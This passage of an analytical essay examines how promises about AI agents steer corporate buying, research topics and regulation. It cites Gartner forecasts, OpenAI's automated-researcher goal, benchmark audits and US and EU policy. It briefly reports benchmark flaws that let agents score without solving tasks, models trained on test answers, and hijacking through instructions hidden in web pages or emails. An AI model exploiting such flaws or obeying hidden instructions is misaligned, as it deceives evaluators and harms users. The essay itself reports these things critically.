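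*5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, a blog post by the software company Tray.ai, reports that 42% of organisations planned to deploy agents within 12 months and another 22% in the year after. If they all did, 81% of organisations would have agents, including the 17% that already had them. But Gartner (2026) still gave 17% as the current figure in October, six months after the Hype Cycle chart came out. If that figure comes from the old survey, it doesn't show how many of the 42% have kept to their plans.

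The blog post also shows how sellers use analysts' reports. It quotes Gartner's warning that agents will become "chaotic and unmanageable" without software to coordinate them, and Tray.ai sells such software.

Gartner had sounded much less enthusiastic in June 2025, when it predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). It also accused many sellers of "agent washing", or selling older products such as chatbots and scripted automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agents were real. The announcement does not explain how Gartner tested them, so the figure is best read as an informed opinion that most of the market was mislabelled.

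Suppose a seller offers a manufacturer an "agent" that enters supplier invoices into its accounts. The buyer could test it with an invoice in an unfamiliar layout that refers to a missing order number. A script would probably stop or enter the wrong number, while an agent should search for the order or ask somebody. The script may still be the better purchase if all the invoices look alike. Gartner's Anushree Verma likewise says that many supposed uses of agents don't need them.

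Agent washing also makes statistics about agents less reliable. A company that buys a relabelled chatbot may say in a survey that it has deployed an agent, and if the chatbot works poorly, the company may report that agents don't work.

The same June announcement contained some very hopeful forecasts, and Gartner soon added bolder ones.

| Gartner's forecast | Published | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations cancel over 40% of agent projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 |
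| 33% of business applications include agentic AI, up from under 1% in 2024 | June 2025 | 2028 |
| Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024 | June 2025 | 2028 |
| 40% of business applications include task-specific agents, up from under 5% | August 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Agentic AI brings in about 30% of revenue from business applications, over $450 billion (best case) | August 2025 | 2035 |

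In June, Gartner expected a third of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028. By August, it expected 40% to include agents by the end of 2026. The forecasts may define agents differently, but a software executive who read both would probably have concluded that she had much less time to add agents to her products than she had thought.

In its August announcement, Gartner (2025) told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their plans for agents or risk falling behind competitors. Each executive who responds by adding an agent to her product moves the industry closer to the 40% that Gartner forecast, so the forecast helps make itself true. Her customers then find an agent in software they already use, whether or not they wanted one. Renaming an existing assistant could also count toward the 40%, unless Gartner checks.

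These forecasts are promises in the sense used here because Gartner has a stake in the market: it sells advice about agents, and both announcements direct clients to its fuller reports. Buyers have a reason to ask Gartner for help whether they worry about missing out or about wasting money. The cancellation forecast can also affect how many projects are cancelled. A finance director who reads it might cancel a weak project sooner, or might save the project by fixing its cost controls.

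### Why buyers start projects that often fail

In a 1965 *Harvard Business Review* article, Theodore Levitt described companies with a "used apple policy". They let others take the first bite of a new product and settled for the second. Fenn has also given clients the opposite warning, that the serious threats to a company's survival probably come from moving too late.

The fear of being late is powerful because a test can be worth funding even when it will probably fail. If an insurer can test an agent for £200,000, and the agent would be worth £2 million if it worked, the test is worth funding when the chance of success is above 10%. A manager who puts the chance at 20% should go ahead. At 5% she should wait, so a promise that raises her estimate from 5% to 20% gets the test funded.

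Now suppose she also fears that competitors with working agents will take £3 million of business from her while she waits. A success would then be worth £5 million, and the test would be worth running if the chance of success is above 4%. She still puts that chance at 5%, so she goes ahead. A warning that late adopters will lose business can therefore increase spending without changing anyone's opinion of the technology. For the same reason, a high failure rate doesn't prove that buyers were foolish.

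A successful test may not lead to deployment. The insurer may have tried the agent on recent claims with complete paperwork, while its ordinary claims are stored in a 20-year-old database that several departments have modified. Gartner warned in June 2025 that connecting agents to old systems often disrupts people's work and requires costly changes. The bill is also hard to predict, because the customer pays for the model by volume and each extra attempt by the agent adds to the total. Even rare errors also add up over a long task.

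Researchers who studied ten customised AI projects in eight Italian firms found that successive waves of hype had inflated managers' expectations, which clashed with users' concerns and with what the organisations were ready for. Projects remained incomplete or produced few tangible results. The firms still often continued them, because a shared vision of AI had become part of how they worked, and because a project could signal that a firm was modern before it produced anything useful. Ten projects are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest why poor results alone may not end a project.

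Gartner (2025), a larger survey, found a similar pattern when it polled marketing technology leaders about agents in October 2025. Among those testing or using agents, 45% thought that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance, yet 89% expected significant benefits from their own agent projects. If both figures describe the same group, at least 34% of it held both views. The two views could be consistent, since a manager may expect better products in future or blame the shortfall on her own company's systems. Half of the leaders said their organisations lacked the technology and data that agents need.

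Surveys that count tests as adoption can therefore be misleading. In this survey, 81% of marketing technology leaders were testing agents or had introduced them. In a Gartner poll of 3,412 webinar attendees in January 2025, 61% worked for organisations that had put at least some money into agentic AI. Both groups were probably more interested in agents than most businesses, and neither figure can be compared with the 17% that had deployed them.

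### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In summer 2025, Project NANDA, a group at MIT, said in its report *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers turned this widely quoted figure into the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The group had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

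The 5% success figure referred to AI tools built for a particular business task. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 25%. The 95% figure includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot, half of which had not looked into the tools. The report encouraged the confusion by also stating that only 5% of pilots produced substantial value.

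Its definition of success was also demanding. A tool counted only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day could easily have failed this test, because few companies measure such savings. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations reporting successful use.

The sample was also small for so precise a number. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. People who agree to an interview or attend an AI conference are not a random sample, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result.

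Project NANDA, which develops technology to connect AI agents, also had an interest in the outcome. It blamed the failures largely on tools that couldn't remember or learn, and recommended agents that could. The statistic was therefore part of an argument for buying agents, though sceptics quote it as proof that AI doesn't work. The report is reasonable evidence that few companies could point to large profits from specialised AI tools in early 2025, but it provides very little evidence about agents, which hardly any of them were using at the time.

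### Jobs cut before the agents arrive

Some companies cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* the following month. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made small or moderate cuts to their workforce, 21% had made large cuts, and 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

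The survey is some of the best evidence that expectations about AI have effects of their own, since software that isn't yet doing a job can't directly explain why the job has gone. But some executives may have drawn a sensible conclusion from real progress in AI, in which case promises mattered less. Others may have wanted to cut costs anyway and cited AI because preparing for it sounds better to investors than weak sales. The survey also counts companies, so it doesn't show how many people lost their jobs.

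The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna had already stopped hiring, and its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it did not replace departing staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again.

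Klarna still kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff. It had found that some customers needed a person and that it had gone too far in doing without human staff. Because it was preparing for its September 2025 public share sale, it also had a reason to advertise its savings from AI.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls its staff had to answer. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. Without a union to challenge its figures, a company may discover such a mistake only after the employees have found other jobs.

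### Deployments that worked

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. Some workers received it months before others, so the researchers could compare people with and without it at the same time. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained around 30%, while the most experienced gained very little.

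This is stronger evidence than any of the surveys above, because the researchers measured the work itself. But the assistant only suggested replies and a person decided whether to send them, so it wasn't an agent. The company gained by helping employees, especially new ones, and would have lost much of that gain if it had stopped hiring beginners in anticipation of AI.

The best evidence that buyers find agents useful is that they keep paying for them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and its number of large customers has grown more than tenfold since September 2025. Fear of missing out can explain why a company tries an agent, but it doesn't explain well why the company's bill keeps growing long after the trial. Some of that spending is surely wasted, since a few managers reward staff for using AI whether or not it helps, and a customer's bill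 doesn't show its profit. Still, what customers spend is stronger evidence than what a marketing manager hopes for next year.

Much of this spending is on programming, where a company can run the agent's code and see whether it works. An insurer can't check so easily whether an agent has settled a claim fairly, and may learn about a mistake only when a customer complains. The promise that agents will replace employees covers both kinds of work, so a buyer can be right to believe it about some departments but not others.

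Old failures are also a poor guide to what agents can do now. A company that ran a pilot in spring 2025 tested a much weaker product than it could buy in December 2026. Gartner first forecast cancellations when the best agents still failed at nearly all freelance projects, and it repeated the forecast in October 2026. Some organisations that cancel projects in 2027 may be giving up on agents that better ones have already replaced.

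## How promises steer research topics and researchers

Researchers, like buyers, often have to commit before they know what agents will be able to do. A doctoral student who chooses a topic in 2026 may still be working on it in 2030. Before choosing, she will probably find out which problems companies say they are about to solve, which tests have public rankings, where she can get computing time, what funders want and who is hiring. Promises about agents can reach her through any of these.

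### OpenAI's automated researcher

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though Altman admitted that OpenAI might totally fail. Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

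According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman was also asked when AGI would arrive and replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He preferred to build an automated researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant, rather than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". In van Lente's terms, OpenAI was replacing a promise that nobody could test with one that at least had a date.

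An earlier version of the goal was narrower. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher, a system that would work out how to make AI act as people intend. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. The 2025 goal covers AI research in general, including alignment.

OpenAI now gives mathematics research lower priority than automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company could probably make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but it considers the other two more urgent. This is a real sacrifice, because mathematics is the field where AI has produced its clearest new insights. Pachocki also believes that OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by focusing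 on self-improvement. Anthropic has since put a similar aim in its prospectus.

Whether the public promise caused any of this is less clear. Altman described the two dates as internal goals that OpenAI had already set. The Information noted after the livestream that an automated researcher had long been the "holy grail" for such companies. Pachocki traces his confidence to results with reasoning models in mid-2023, and says that OpenAI had begun to concentrate on a few directions around 2017, after several projects kept improving with more computing power. The announcement therefore made an existing plan public. It may also have made the plan harder to drop, but that effect would be visible only if OpenAI had wanted to drop it.

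OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, announced that the company had met its first deadline. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, and one team had stopped holding technical help sessions for colleagues because so few came.

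The post acknowledges that OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents were not the only cause of the extra experiments. It also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents did.

The 3.1 workdays figure measures how long agents ran, so one agent left running for a full day and night counts as three workdays. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported it as three days of "research output", a much stronger claim, much as Altman's "may" had become "will".

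In one sense, OpenAI met its intern goal, which fits METR's finding that agents could finish week-long software tasks by November. But the post doesn't give a score that a system had to reach to count as an intern, so it would have been hard to show that OpenAI had missed the goal.

OpenAI kept the 2028 date. Kahn describes the full researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision, which agents hardly did in 2026. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Pachocki said AI could finish over a weekend experiments that once took him a week of coding, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". If van Lente's cycle holds, OpenAI's next internal targets should involve choosing questions and designing experiments. The new goal may also prove as easy to redefine as the old one. Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new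 AGI", when OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement on the same day.

### How a benchmark decides what counts as progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a real bug report and the program's code, then runs tests that the agent can't see. The agent scores a point if the tests pass, so an unreadable fix can score as much as a clean one, and an agent that stops to ask a sensible question about the bug report scores nothing.

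Reviewers can see at once what a researcher has achieved by raising a coding agent's SWE-bench score from 60% to 65%. A researcher who instead teaches agents to ask better questions has to persuade reviewers that this matters and invent a way to measure it, so students will probably choose the first kind of project. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that chasing top scores persists because it brings reputation and money, even though benchmarks predict performance in real use poorly.

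Benchmarks also affect what agents become good at. Companies train models on tasks that a computer can grade automatically, and these tasks can also serve as tests. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. This is one reason coding agents improved before agents for office work. It also made promises about programmers easier to turn into research projects than promises about managers.

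Errors in a benchmark can mislead everyone who uses it. For *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws that could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some of the customers' requests were impossible and the scoring rule gave full marks for leaving the database unchanged. WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as an answer when the right one was 63 minutes.

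In 2024 OpenAI helped to clean up SWE-bench by choosing 500 problems that human programmers had checked. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them. It had re-examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the total, had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. An agent that wrote only correct fixes could therefore score only about 84%, unless it guessed what the faulty tests required or had been trained on the answers. OpenAI found signs that leading models had been trained on some of them. Researchers competing over the last few points may have raised their scores without building better agents.

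People keep building new tests, partly because the old ones stop being useful. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, into groups that could overlap. It put 1,005 papers on language models under evaluation and benchmarks, and 750 under agents and tool use. Tests of research agents have multiplied too. *rTaste* (2026), which tests agents' judgement at the start of a project, cites several others from 2025 and 2026, including EXP-Bench and AIRS-Bench. Some of these tests measure the planning and judgement that OpenAI's intern lacked. They could steer research towards the 2028 goal even among people with no connection to OpenAI, though researchers might have built the same tests without that goal, simply because they noticed that agents were bad at planning.

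### Computing time, grants and jobs

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, enough to pay for at least one junior researcher at most universities. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a university group has to pay the customer price unless a company gives it credits.

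This limits which questions academics can study. A university team can test a company's agent, find its weaknesses or write better instructions for it, but it usually can't train a rival model from scratch. Evaluation papers may be popular partly because researchers can afford to produce them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that companies with the most computing power have a practical advantage in setting the field's goals. Pachocki makes a similar point from the industry side, writing that progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

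Funders have also asked for work on agents. In December 2023, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agentic AI and how to make it safe. The British government's research agency ARIA invited proposals for "AI scientists", systems that can plan and run laboratory experiments. It received 245 proposals and gave about £500,000 to each of the 12 it chose. In November 2025, a US presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use federal scientific data to train models and create agents that test hypotheses.

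These calls give researchers a reason to describe their work in terms of agents. A chemist who has spent ten years automating her laboratory might apply to ARIA for funding to build an "AI scientist" and continue much the same work. Three examples can't show what share of research money has moved to agents, or how much of the relabelled work has changed.

Researchers' move from universities to companies began long before the current promises. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and about 42% stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022 and Auto-GPT the following spring, so promises about language-model agents can't have caused this shift, though they may have kept it going.

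Pay for a few people in AI became extraordinary in 2025. In June, Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though people at Meta disputed his account. *The New York Times* reported that Meta offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his doctorate and co-founded a start-up making agents. Doctoral students in the field could see from such offers where the most money was. But Meta called its goal "personal superintelligence" and was also trying to catch up with its rivals' models, so it was not paying only for work on agents.

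Some researchers have changed companies to work on safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic to work on alignment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He left Anthropic about six months later for another start-up. Well-known resignations like these show why individuals moved, but not whether more people moved from safety to product work than the other way.

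### How much research has moved to agents

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed the keywords of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found that papers about agents were rare but increasing quickly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counted methods for self-improving coding agents in a hand-picked collection. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025, since updated with figures to May 2026) searched the computer science literature as a whole for the phrase "agentic AI".

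| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part of year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the keyword "agent" or "LLM agents" at five conferences | 1 | 12 | 51 | not covered |
| Methods for self-improving coding agents | 2 | 6 | 25 | 75 |
| Works mentioning "agentic AI", per 100,000 in computer science | not given | not given | 273 | 807 |

All three counts grew much faster than AI research overall, but the share of research devoted to agents depends heavily on the counting method. Khanbayov and Kurban combined four overlapping keywords and found more than 150 agent papers in 2025, just under 1% of that year's 19,800. PIRA Blog counted 750 papers on agents and tool use at the 2026 ICLR conference, about 14% of the 5,357 that ICLR (2026) reports accepting. Some of that difference is a year's growth, but much of it probably comes from the blog's broader category, since a paper on how models use a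 calculator could count as tool use without anyone calling the model an agent.

The phrase "agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023, so a search for it misses older work on the same subject and picks up papers whose authors merely adopted the industry's term. Petrova and colleagues searched for other phrases and still found a steep rise, to between 680 and 1,444 works per 100,000 in early 2026, so the growth is unlikely to be only a change of vocabulary.

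Research on earlier kinds of agents outlasted the promises. Papers on agent communication languages reached their largest share of computer science in 2003, three years after the last year covered by Ovum's market forecast. The Semantic Web was a plan to label web pages so that software could understand them. Papers on its services peaked in 2008, two years after Tim Berners-Lee, who had proposed the plan, and his colleagues admitted that it remained "largely unrealised". Grants run for years, and people who have spent a decade learning a subject don't drop it when press coverage fades. Research on agents may therefore keep growing for some time even if today's promises disappoint.

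Agents have also made papers easier to write, so recent totals are harder to interpret. ICLR received 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that agents can now produce thousands of plausible papers at low cost. In September 2026, arXiv, the website where most AI papers first appear, received a record 40,363 submissions, and from October it limited each person to two new submissions a month. Some of the growth in papers about agents may therefore come from work done by agents rather than from a change in what people want to study.

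None of these counts can show why researchers changed topic, and Khanbayov and Kurban say that explaining the growth is beyond the scope of their analysis. Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce can't explain the papers submitted to ICLR 2025, because they were due by the start of October 2024, three months before he wrote it. Auto-GPT, the first SWE-bench scores or earlier promises could explain them.

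The growth of research on diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise, also suggests that research on agents could have grown without chief executives' promises. The five conferences had almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and about 2,101 in 2025. The method behind the surge appeared in 2020, and the deadlines for the 2022 conferences had passed before Stable Diffusion was released to the public in August 2022. A good technical result was apparently enough to start the growth, and publicity may have added to it later.

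A fast-growing topic can also stall. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a set of warning signs, including rapid growth at several conferences, on topics from 2022. Of the 71 topics that showed all the signs, only 19 at least tripled over the next three years. Agents and several other topics showed the same signs in 2025, and the counts for 2026 suggest that agents will be among those that take off.

### Whether a single goal narrows the field

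Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote about AGI, but much of their argument applies to agents. They think that a single grand goal creates an illusion of agreement, because people use the same word for different things, and that it makes what the field pursues depend on luck and money. One of their examples is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would mean systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that has little to do with science. A promise of general ability also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and who should have a say in it.

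They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more people in choosing them. The automated researcher is a more specific goal than AGI, since it has a date and a recognisable job. But it leaves less room for other goals, because a company that believes self-improvement is its only way to stay at the frontier has little reason to spread its computing power across many projects.

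Visions of the future can narrow research by making the alternatives look outdated, so that nobody has to show they are wrong. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares an essay by Altman with one by Amodei and finds that both present powerful AI as the next stage of history. Timaite and Castelle write that university researchers have also spread the hype about agents. Both papers analyse what people wrote, so they can't show whether any reader gave up a project because of it.

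Defenders of shared goals reply that a field needs some agreement to make progress, because nobody can tell whose method is best if a hundred groups each study a different problem with a different test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a milder version of this view, that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They reject it because AGI's appeal is that it offers one vision for the whole field, but they accept that a common goal can be vital in some cases, such as responding to climate change.

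The history of neural networks supports both sides. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. But a shared benchmark helped to end the neglect. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Sceptics could compare the two numbers, and many changed their research within a year or two. The contest helped because it specified the task but left the method open. A goal that also specifies the method, such as building larger language models, doesn't give outsiders the same chance to show that a different method works better.

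Conference papers show some narrowing of research topics. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the five most popular topics take up a growing share of papers. Work on older problems, such as deciding whom "she" refers to in a sentence, has levelled off or declined. This may be partly because language models became good at many of these tasks, and researchers tend to leave a problem once it is mostly solved. Across all five conferences, papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. The number of other papers also grew, from about 11,200 to about 16,100. Research on the inner workings of neural networks nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025.

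The number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of the resources behind it, though. A project that ran on one chip counts as much as one that used a whole data centre, so computing power could be far more concentrated than the list of topics suggests. This matters most for approaches that work only at a large scale, as language models did. Supporters of such an approach can publish every year and still never get a training run large enough to test it.

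## How promises direct the attention of regulators

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The final text set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk uses of AI. Lawmakers working on this timescale have to guess what AI will be able to do years later, and the companies that build it readily offer predictions. Such promises can make delay seem harmful, put a new product on the agenda or change the words officials use.

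### The race argument

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order described a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* quotes his warning that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

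The value officials place on winning the AI race can determine whether they support a safety rule. Suppose a state's rule would prevent $1 billion of harm, but the delay it causes would lower the country's chance of winning by one percentage point. If officials believe winning is worth $50 billion, the delay costs $0.5 billion and the rule is worth having. If they come to believe winning is worth $1 trillion, the same delay costs $10 billion and the rule no longer seems worthwhile, even though its expected effects on safety and delay haven't changed.

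Agents that can do twenty times as much valuable work can probably also do more damage, so a rule governing them should often prevent more harm. If the harm prevented also grew twentyfold, to $20 billion, the rule would again be worth having. The argument also assumes that coming second is worth little. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* promises that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. But some customers already choose cheaper Chinese models over the best American ones, so being first doesn't win the whole market.

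Trump's order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except on subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI.

A year later, Congress has not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override parts of a law like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such power. Colorado had already backed down in May, replacing its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices before any court had ruled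 on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

In Congress, the argument has recently moved the other way. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November, Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

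The AI race was only one of Trump's reasons for his order. He also objected to companies having to follow 50 sets of rules, to what he saw as ideological bias in state laws, and to states regulating business beyond their borders. The order doesn't mention agents, and he wanted lighter regulation before companies made most of their 2025 promises about them. He had revoked his predecessor's AI order that January, in his first week back in office. Many lawmakers were not persuaded by the argument about the race. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and ASIS International reports that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures that year. The promised benefits of winning the race clearly help officials justify their decisions, but it's much harder to show that they change those decisions.

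The European case is similarly mixed. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, citing competitiveness. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk AI. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed that these duties would start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025, stayed in place.

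The Commission's main practical reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. That would have been a problem even without a race. Fear of falling behind may have made postponement easier to accept than enforcing the law with temporary guidance.

### Rules written for agents

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, asked the public how to make AI agents secure. One of its concerns was hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. In February, the center announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents work securely for their users and with one another's systems. Another part of NIST proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. An airline, for example,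 needs to know whether a traveller authorised the agent trying to change her ticket.

By then programmers were using agents every day and researchers had shown that hijacking worked, so NIST didn't need a promise to see that agents mattered. The industry's influence is easier to see in the initiative's aim, which is to have people adopt agents widely and with confidence. NIST could instead have started by asking which tasks nobody should give to an agent. But it writes voluntary standards, often with industry, and can't ban anything. It also has good reason to act on forecasts, since a standard can take years to write and redesigning products that millions of people already use is expensive.

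The AI Act contains no rules specifically for agents. It defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An agent built on a language model easily fits this definition. The difficulty is that many of the Act's duties depend on what the provider intends the system to do.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so its maker will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. If the agent is sold as a general office assistant, it may not be high-risk until an employer tells it to rank applicants. The employer can then count as the provider and take on duties designed for a manufacturer, although it may know very little about how the model works. "Intended purpose" is therefore a poor way to decide who has to do the safety work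 for a product sold mainly on its ability to do almost anything.

The Act's rules on models partly fill this gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and officials deciding which models qualify can consider how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use. The Act has therefore applied to agents from the start, but it divides responsibility for them awkwardly.

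### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI" (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). The order followed a summit with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It applies to websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not laws. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the new term covers exactly the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, which includes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. An email spam filter would probably qualify.

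AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order therefore gives existing products the name of something that companies have only promised.

The new name could cause practical problems. If an agency publishes advice on buying "SI", a reader can't tell from the title whether it concerns a chatbot or a machine cleverer than any person. A legislator who wanted to restrict superintelligence in the stricter sense would have to define it carefully so that the law didn't also cover ordinary software such as spam filters. Dickey points out that companies will also have to work with both terms, because existing laws and contracts still use "AI". The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

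So far there is little sign that the new name has changed a decision about money or safety. Giella found that some agencies still use "AI", even though Trump has called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". In MacKenzie's terms, this is at most generic performativity, because some people use the idea but nobody has shown that it makes a difference.

The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on the day of the order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after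 the deadline for hiring auditors.

The accord continues the approach of *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), the White House order Trump signed in June. In it, he credited America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden companies with regulation. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the order's voluntary framework, in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers can ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to qualify.

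A company that ignores a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law, but not a fine. Even so, the accord places more demands on AI companies than the December 2025 order, which targeted the states. Promises of very powerful AI can also give a government a reason to be cautious. In early December, Trump said that superintelligence "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

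### Who gets the blame when an agent fails

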